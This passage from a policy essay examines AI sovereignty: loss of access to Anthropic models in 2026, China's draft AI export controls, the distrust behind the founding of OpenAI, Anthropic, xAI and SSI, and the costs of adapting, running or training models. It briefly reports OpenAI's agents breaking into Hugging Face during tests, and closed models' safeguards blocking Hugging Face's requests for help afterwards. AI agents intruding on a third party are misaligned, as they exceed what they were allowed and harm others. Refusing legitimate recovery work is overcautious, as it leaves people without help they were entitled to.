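Britain's experience should worry states that hope to earn access through cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the order did not exempt Britain in return. Britain already had a sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to spend, and Canada had committed C$2 billion to domestic computing power in 2024, so both were hedging before they lost access.

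In Canada, the withdrawal immediately harmed businesses such as Legion, whose Canadian teams lost a model they used at work. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, told the G7 gathering that democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. Gomez would benefit from such a policy, but a second source among allies would also help countries that don't want to choose between Washington and Beijing.

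### What the count of projects can show

The CNAS index listed 139 projects when it was published in April 2026 and 184 in August. This increase of 45 does not show a reaction to the events of June, because the data end on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the controls. CNAS counts only 41 projects that began in the first half of 2026, so at least four of the 45 started before 2026 but were not listed in April.

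The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the two versions. This could reflect growing distrust, since a government that feared dependence would avoid foreign partners. But a project without a disclosed partner can still run on imported chips, and a new project may not have chosen its suppliers yet.

CNAS also found that interest has spread much further than capability. In 2023 only 16 governments in the index backed sovereign AI projects, and most of them were wealthy. Ten countries entered for the first time in the first half of 2026, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. Yet 40% of countries in the index have just one project, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment. Only a few countries, such as India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes for computing power, models and data.

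In mid-November the public version of the CNAS index still ended in June. Even after CNAS adds data for the second half of the year, a small increase would not prove that governments ignored the order, because many would need a new budget before they could launch anything.

In the first six months, governments therefore responded mostly with statements and diplomacy. Europe opened a call for bids but has not awarded any money, France promised funds, and India sought a larger budget. Germany's plan to help found three leading AI laboratories is more ambitious, but its target date is 2030. None of these governments has shown a frontier model that it trained in response to the June withdrawal, which is unsurprising given how long the work takes.

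### When Washington distrusted its supplier

The US government had its own dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to stop the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes", and in February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Rozenshtein calls it legally dubious.

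The Pentagon wanted suppliers to be unable to refuse any use that the military considered lawful, so it turned to Anthropic's competitors. Within hours of its break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told Bloomberg that engineers had started work on bringing several models into government-owned environments. That would make the models harder for their developers to switch off.

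The US government also tried to change the terms for every AI supplier. HSF Kramer describes proposed contract clauses that would let the government use the AI tools it buys as it sees fit. A presidential memorandum on national security went further on 5 June, requiring that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Seven days later, the government made Anthropic cut off access for allies, some of whom were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

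The memorandum is good evidence that distrust of hosted AI is not limited to weak or anti-American governments. The US government, the world's best-supplied customer, also decided that a vendor's promise was not enough. But it did not need to train a frontier model itself, because it could choose among several American developers of similar quality, offer them large contracts, and if necessary use the law against them. Under the rule for building, switching was easy and it lost little by using a different model.

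A state that depends on a foreign developer can copy the contract clauses, but it has no jurisdiction over the developer. It would have to hold the model weights to get close to the protection that the memorandum demands for American forces.

Distrust did not completely end the relationship either. In April, two months after the designation, Anthropic let the US government and a few other organisations test an earlier Mythos model. The government evidently still wanted the best cyber tool available, even from a company it had labelled a risk. Other customers may also complain about a supplier but keep using it where nothing else is as good.

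### China's draft controls

Many users who distrusted Washington after June looked to Chinese open-weight models, which were already popular. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the Chinese models' share grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Chinese models now underlie national projects in six countries in the CNAS index, including Egypt, Singapore and Thailand.

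On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published by AsiaOne that month, reports that the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

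The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order, which cut off people who used a model on American servers. It would leave that kind of access alone and control the transfer of the technology itself. It would do least harm to customers of hosted Chinese services and to anyone who has already downloaded a model, but it could affect governments that want Chinese companies to install or help build new systems. Kazakhstan is one example. Its national model, AlemLLM, had direct technical support from the Chinese developer 01.AI and reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base.

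Users who treat Qwen or Kimi as insurance are only partly protected. They can keep the version they have stored, but Beijing would have a say in whether they get a better one. Simplified licensing may be a formality, or it may let officials hold back a release they consider too useful to foreigners. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, so some of the uncertainty has already begun.

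The draft also weakens the case for the usual advice to have one supplier in each producer state. Suppose, with invented figures, that each government has a 10% chance of restricting supply in a given year. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of losing both suppliers in the same year is 1%. But a crisis over Taiwan could lead both governments to restrict AI exports at once. If the chance of a crisis with that effect is 3% a year, the risk of losing both suppliers is at least 3%, three times the estimate that assumes independence. A stored copy of an open-weight model would still work in that year.

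## Firms that built their own AI because they doubted another developer

Governments that lost access to American models in June 2026 mostly asked for it back. Years earlier, several AI researchers and entrepreneurs had gone much further by starting new developers after falling out with existing ones. They doubted that the other developer would build powerful AI safely, or that its leaders should hold the power such AI would give them, and were not worried about supply.

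Much of the evidence about these firms' motives comes from a lawsuit. In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning its non-profit mission. The trial in spring 2026 drew on private emails and sworn testimony. The emails are generally better evidence than the testimony, because the witnesses had billions of dollars and their reputations at stake.

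### OpenAI against Google

Musk distrusted Google's plans for AI before OpenAI existed. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* recounts that he invested $5 million in DeepMind, a London lab, to keep an eye on the technology, and tried in 2013 to stop Google from buying the lab. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and agreed to a safety council that included Musk. The council met once, and Musk concluded it was "basically bullshit".

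On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, which Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it when the right course was unclear.

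Musk gave the jury a more personal explanation. He said that Google's co-founder Larry Page would not have minded AI wiping out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting (Aaj TV, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Musk wanted an open-source non-profit, which he saw as the opposite of Google. This is Musk's recollection of a private argument, but other evidence supports the general point. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to develop AI more safely than the profit-driven companies run by the founders of Google and Facebook.

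OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would develop AI to benefit humanity, free from the need to make money. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. Because the announcement was also meant to recruit, the founders' private emails are a better guide to what they feared.

The founders soon qualified their promise of openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to the others that they should share less as they got closer to very powerful AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

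OpenAI's founders had promised to do without profit, but by 2017 they had decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Musk wanted to control it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only at first, but would not sign a contract saying so. When his co-founders asked what would happen if Musk died, he reportedly said he might pass control to his children.

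The founders set up OpenAI to prevent any one person from controlling AGI. In September 2017, less than two years later, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They added that Musk's own terms would let him become a dictator.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". He evidently still distrusted DeepMind after giving up on OpenAI as a counterweight.

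Distrust of Google probably best explains why OpenAI began, because the same fear of the company appears in private emails over more than three years. The founders were also ambitious. Altman wanted to build the technology first, and Brockman testified that Musk hoped control of OpenAI would help him raise $80 billion for a city on Mars.

OpenAI now needs financial returns. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Brockman acknowledged holding a stake worth more than $20 billion in the for-profit company. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman defends the for-profit structure as the only way to pay for safe and powerful AI. The non-profit still exists, but Musk argues that Altman and Brockman have sidelined it.

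No court has settled whether OpenAI's leaders broke a binding promise. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). A ruling in his favor would still have come more than ten years after the promise.

### Anthropic against OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues to found Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and that its founders were not confident it would go well. Those concerns gave them a reason to care about safety, but don't explain why they needed a new company to work on it.

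Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* supplies many of the details, based on interviews with people at both companies. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. In 2018 Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him.

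Other quarrels were about status. Amodei kept Brockman off OpenAI's language-model project, felt that Altman played down his contributions, and was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about a memo in which he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair but admitted he did not know exactly what they were. Much of the memo came second-hand from Mira Murati, another executive.

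Distrust and rivalry are hard to separate here, because both would lead Amodei to demand more power. Someone who thinks a colleague will mishandle a dangerous technology has good reason to want that colleague off the project. The actions of Amodei and his co-founders after they started their own company are a better test of their motives.

Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted companies that sell products with companies that do safety research and address AI's dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. By March 2026 Anthropic was worth more than $300 billion and was preparing to go public. Selling products has clearly become a larger part of the company than the memo suggests, although the mix is too hard to measure to prove that the founders abandoned it.

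In 2023, Anthropic also made a promise that outsiders could check. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

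Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for dropping a promise that might have forced it to stop competing: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It now publishes safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, along with a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It kept the promises it could meet while competing. In 2025 it put in place the stricter safeguards it had promised against chemical and biological misuse, at what it called a reasonable cost.

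Distrust of OpenAI's leadership could also have led to one fewer AI developer. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and within days discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the company's leadership. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk had lost trust in Altman by late 2022. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. That month he also incorporated xAI, which later built such systems.

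At the trial, Musk said that the path to safe AI was for its builders not to need financial returns. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. It also reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, has tended to post racist messages and create sexual images of people without their consent. Musk may well have distrusted OpenAI, but he gave xAI the structure that he said made OpenAI unsafe. His wish to control a leading developer, already clear in 2017, explains xAI better than distrust does.

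Commercial interest could also override Musk's distrust of a competitor. In February 2026 he called Anthropic "evil", but in May his rocket company SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, leased Anthropic an entire data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. xAI had built the data centre to compete with companies like Anthropic.

Sutskever's case is more ambiguous. In 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss Altman. The directors fired him, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month.

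When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He described the purpose of Safe Superintelligence as a new kind of research and did not mention distrust. He still held a financial stake in OpenAI, which gave him some reason to be tactful. Distrust probably played some part, since he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened.

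Safe Superintelligence's founders promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to shield that work from short-term commercial pressure. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reports that the company raised more than $1 billion. Its promise is easier to keep than Anthropic's was, as long as investors fund research without asking for revenue.

### Whether safer entrants make the race more dangerous

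Each of these founders could argue that the world would be safer with a more responsible developer at the frontier. Critics reply that each new competitor leaves every developer less time to be careful.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Hassabis had planned to reach artificial general intelligence first and then use Google's lead to work on safety. In his account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever founded OpenAI because they did not trust Hassabis with that much power, and the lead that the plan depended on disappeared.

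This can happen even if nobody hurries. Suppose *n* developers work independently, and each is equally likely to finish at any point in the next 36 months. On average, the first finishes after 36/(*n* + 1) months, and the second finishes the same number of months later. With two developers, the leader finishes after 12 months on average and has another 12 months to work on safety before the other catches up. Both figures fall to nine months with three developers and six months with five.

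The case for a safer third developer depends on whether its founders were right to distrust the first two. If the first two would both have used their lead for safety work, a careful newcomer cuts the time for that work from 12 months to nine. If neither would have used any of it for safety, the newcomer raises the average from zero to three months, because it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first and using its nine months well. In both cases, everyone else has less time to prepare.

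Competitors do hurry. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to offer recruits more money because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei argued for scaling up OpenAI's language models as fast as possible, though without releasing them immediately. Hao also reports that Google's leaders did not fully commit to such models until ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI therefore probably made the race start sooner, perhaps by years. A later start would have left more time for safety research, even if someone would have built the technology anyway, as Altman believed in 2015.

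Anthropic replies that a company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone, which it calls a "race to the top". *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, adds that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. A researcher outside the leading companies might study last year's models and miss a danger that appears only in this year's.

There is some evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. GovAI finds that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks. Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence, because the British government also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But regulators can more easily require a practice that a leading company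 already follows.

Competitors can also pull the entrant's standards down, which weakens the argument. Anthropic loosened its own policy partly because others had not agreed to stop. When it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, its competitors accepted the terms it had rejected. New entrants seem able to spread safety practices that are easy to adopt, such as published frameworks and filters for dangerous requests, but they have not persuaded anyone to slow down, which is what the critics most want.

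### Customers that spread their suppliers

Most companies that use AI aren't trying to change how others build it. When they doubt a supplier, they usually add another. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while Anthropic's two best models were still unavailable, reports that Siemens, Renault and Orange had recently confirmed that they use models from Europe, the United States and China. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside several American and European models. Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek.

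These companies could hardly have chosen, tested and installed so many models in the few weeks since the June order. They probably started using several suppliers earlier, for reasons that may include price and performance, and the order prompted them to mention it. Having several suppliers is still useful, because a second order from Washington could remove Renault's Google and Microsoft models together but would leave the company with Mistral and DeepSeek.

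Specialists interviewed by Raconteur agree that most European businesses put performance first. Francesca Musiani of CNRS, the French national research centre, finds that they rank productivity and competitiveness ahead of full sovereignty. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe sees more concern among companies with valuable trade secrets, and Tim Pfaelzer of the software company Veeam sees more in regulated sectors such as finance and energy. This is expert judgement, not purchasing data, but the companies' behaviour supports it. In May 2026 Thales and Telefónica both signed agreements with Google Cloud for "sovereign" services. In June the German software company SAP wrote that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

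A few companies go beyond adding suppliers. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought a stake in Mistral, and Meyers thinks protecting its secrets was probably a major reason. A shareholder can influence a developer and get some warning of its plans without training a model itself. Raconteur also reports a concern that firms worried about sovereignty will not adopt AI at all, which would protect them from being cut off but deprive them of the benefits of using it.

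### Customers that trained their own models

Clear cases of customers training models because they distrusted a supplier are rare, and the best come from companies that sell AI coding tools. The hold-up problem is severe for these companies because the developer that supplies their main input can also sell a competing product.

Windsurf, an American coding tool, relied heavily on Anthropic's models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to those models with less than a week's notice. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell the models to OpenAI. Windsurf could fall back on its own coding models, SWE-1, which it had released in May. The cut-off came too late to be the reason Windsurf built them, but it showed that building them had been sensible.

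Cursor's maker, Anysphere, also depended on outside developers. Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Anysphere released its own coding model, Composer, that October. Anysphere promoted Composer mainly for its speed and kept offering Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside it. It already had a commercial case for building its own model, and competition from a supplier probably strengthened that case. A model that only has to write code can also be much smaller and cheaper than a frontier model without being much worse at coding.

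Microsoft is the largest customer to have built its own models alongside those of a close partner. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but in November 2023 it learned of chief executive Sam Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. In 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to lead a new AI division, and named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained itself.

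Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited its independent AI development. A new agreement in October 2025 let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence independently and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The following month, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced $15 billion of new funding for Anthropic. Microsoft then had long-term rights to OpenAI's models, a stake in Anthropic, and models of its own.

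The boardroom crisis gave Microsoft good reason to worry about depending on OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that distrust was Microsoft's main motive for building its own AI. Microsoft sells software to most of the world's offices, so it would want its own AI for commercial reasons, and cheaper in-house models would raise its profits even if OpenAI were perfectly reliable. Microsoft also kept working with OpenAI. After the verdict in May 2026, it said it remained committed to that work, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

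### After the intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's safety assurance failed in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, harming a company that had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. If doubts about safety lead customers to build their own models, some customers should have built one, or at least planned to, after the intrusion.

There is no clear case of a company or government that began training a model because of this danger. Oversight is a better response, because a customer's own model would not change how OpenAI runs its tests, but outside assessment of the company might.

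Some companies may have moved work away from OpenAI, which would be hard to see from outside. It would also be hard to tell whether they were responding to the June order, since both events gave customers a reason to use several suppliers.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built their own AI because they doubted another developer's safety. They expected to reach the frontier and influence how others developed the technology, and they had the skills and wealthy backers to try. But a bank or hospital that worries about OpenAI's agents has little prospect of changing OpenAI by competing with it.

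Entering the field has also become much more expensive. In February 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. By late 2025, Axios estimated that training a single frontier-sized model cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and expected that to approach $1 billion soon.

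## What independence costs and how much of it each actor can buy

Most banks and hospitals could pay for some independence, though few could pay to develop a frontier model. Adapting a small open-weight model can take a few hours on one chip, while keeping pace with the leading developers takes billions of dollars a year. A state or firm therefore has to decide how much independence to pay for between these two extremes.

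### Running and adapting a model

The cheapest step is to adapt a model published by someone else. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, this can fit a general model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end chip. A national model with its own language data takes more work, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at less than $10 million.

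A large model costs more to run because it has to fit into the chips' memory. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more chips for running it. Judging by the price of larger sites, 64 chips would cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million, including the building and power equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts. At that rate, the cluster would cost $5 billion to $7 billion, or $50,000 to $70,000 per chip. The cluster total is somewhat higher than the $3 billion to $5 billion that Woodward and Rogoyski quote from a consultancy.

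One set of 64 chips can serve only a limited number of people at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to serve its government and critical infrastructure, plus tens of millions a year for staff to test and operate the models. Many states could afford that, but a good number would be starting without any AI data centres, which Song and colleagues report that only 32 countries have. For about $4.2 million, a buyer could barely get the hardware for one copy of Kimi K3. According to CNAS, the University of Cape Town has a grant of that size for AI servers, which it hopes 300 people at five or more institutions will share by the third year.

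### Training a model and keeping pace

Training a model from scratch is relatively cheap if it doesn't have to be among the best. South Korea's A.X K1 used up to 1,536 chips for 73 days, or at most 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments could multiply that several times, but a mid-sized state or a large company could still afford it. CNAS counts 21 government-backed projects of this kind, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

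Frontier models cost far more, and the price is rising quickly. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Estimates for individual models have risen more slowly. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive training run costing roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, so the cost has about doubled each year. The chart covers only some models and may miss the most expensive recent ones.

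A training budget depends heavily on which of these growth rates is assumed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from the $480 million that xAI's Grok 4 cost to train, excluding staff, and assumes that costs grow 2.4-fold a year, which puts the leading run of 2028 at $6.6 billion. That run would cost $3.8 billion if costs only doubled each year, and nearly $21 billion if they grew 3.5-fold.

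A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Customers pay for part of that, so the figure overstates what it costs to stay at the frontier. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI together. Some of them still remain within months of the frontier, so a developer can evidently get close with a leaner programme.

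Money can't buy capacity immediately either. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100s, the chip analysts use as a standard unit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, but this adds fairly little to the total cost of a site. A one-gigawatt site costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, and writing off its $38 billion capital cost over five years adds another $7.6 billion a year. Even doubling the entire operating bill would raise the total by only about a tenth. Waiting years for power and cooling equipment is probably a bigger obstacle.

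Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff account for a quarter to half of development costs, and Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite having plenty of chips and data. They hope other countries could attract researchers back, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago and now work in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would return. Citations are also a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because developers publish little of what they know about doing so. More encouragingly for recruiters, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

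| Step | Rough cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model | A few hours on one chip, up to several million dollars for a national model | Most firms and cities |
| Run a large open-weight model | $3 million to $4.5 million for one set of chips, and up to low hundreds of millions for a whole government | Large firms and many states |
| Train a model well behind the frontier | About $8 million in computing, plus staff, data and failed runs | Large firms and mid-sized states |
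| Train one frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and soon billions | A few rich states, for a while |
| Keep pace with the frontier | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year | The leading developers, and perhaps a group of states |

### The falling price of an older model

Matching any given model becomes cheaper over time, even as the frontier becomes more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better training methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so matching today's model two years from now should take one eighth of the computing. As chips improve, a dollar also buys about 49% more computing each year. A model that costs $480 million today would cost $60 million to match in two years with better methods alone, and about $27 million with cheaper computing as well.

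Prices for customers have fallen similarly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a Mozilla estimate that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost $0.40 in mid-2026, down from about $20 three years earlier.

Some followers have reduced their computing needs by more than better methods would explain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh as much computing, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. The eight-month rule predicts a reduction of only about 40% over that period. Moonshot may have had other advantages, such as training on the output of other companies' models, which the White House accuses Chinese developers of doing improperly. If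 that accounts for much of the reduction, followers need access to the leaders' models to save as much computing.

The leaders use the better methods too, and they increase their computing fivefold a year. If a state matched the frontier today and then kept its spending constant, cheaper chips and better methods would make its training about 4.2 times as effective each year, while the leaders' training would become about 14 times as effective. The state would fall behind the best open-weight models after about ten months, and after two years it would be 11 months behind the leaders. This assumes that performance depends only on computing and methods, and that good methods reach everyone at once, which favors the state.

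### How far open-weight models trail

Downloading is therefore a better choice than training for most states, provided they can accept the lag. Several measurements from the second half of 2026 put the lag at a few months. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimated 4.4 months in September, close to Epoch AI's earlier figure of four. Sebastian Raschka, an AI engineer, measures how long before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and most of the others were two to six months behind. The lag then grows until the next open-weight release. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

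Mozilla's figures also give a rough idea of how the lag limits what a model can do. The best closed models complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours, and the task length they can handle at that rate doubles every 5.5 months. A model 4.4 months behind should then do as well on tasks of roughly five to seven hours. A model 11 months behind, like that of the state with constant spending, should do as well only on tasks of two to three hours. The difference hardly matters for translating letters, but it would matter to a ministry that wants an AI agent to rewrite a large piece of software.

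Open-weight models lag further on some kinds of work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the lag at four months on separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and seven months on simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

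| Kind of work | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index of many tests | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Separate cyber tasks | About 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated attacks on a whole network | About 7 months | AISI |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Long tasks probably widen the gap because small weaknesses accumulate. If one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%, the first completes all 32 steps of a task 52% of the time and the second only 19%. AISI's simulated network has 32 steps, and Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. AISI warns that its network tests can't show whether a model fails because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also treats these tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer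 of them.

For similar reasons, a model's rank depends on the test. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk in which Kimi K3 ranked third on a well-known coding test but tenth on an index of practical work by AI agents. A buyer should therefore test models on its own work before relying on a general figure such as four months.

The buyer's hardware also matters, because these comparisons mostly use models that run on large hosted systems. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year. A small firm that runs everything on its own premises may therefore be many months behind, while a government with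 a large cluster may be only a few months behind.

A weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses the request. According to @IT, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help after the July intrusion, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used a GLM model from Z.ai instead.

### What remains foreign

Even at these prices, independence is seldom complete, because many national projects still rely on American partners and chips. China is a partial exception, since Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. Other countries could perhaps buy Chinese chips one day, but they would then depend on Beijing for replacements.

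National models, too, are often built on foreign ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT among the models built on Meta's Llama. The United Arab Emirates built K2-Think, a leading national model, on Alibaba's Qwen only months after announcing a huge data-centre project with American companies. Mistral's models offer a European base, but Chavez found no new national project built on them between February and the end of 2025.

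Fewer good open-weight models may be available to build on in future. Meta kept its newer Muse Spark model closed, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model. RedMonk found that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. In late July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models.

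At a 10% yearly risk, building would spare the invented state an expected loss of €200 million a year for €130 million, but only if it removed the whole risk. If the remaining ties to imported chips and foreign base models leave half the risk in place, building saves only €100 million a year, which is less than it costs. It would have to remove at least 65% of the expected loss to cover its cost.

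Building looks even worse compared with adding a second supplier, which also halves the expected loss but costs only €10 million a year. However high the risk, building would cost the state €120 million more a year for the same protection. Only another benefit worth that much, such as a domestic industry, could justify it. Building may reduce the expected loss by more than half for a state that already has its chips installed, since an embargo would hurt it only slowly. The estimate of half could be about right for a state that has to replace its chips often to stay near the frontier.

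### Sharing the cost

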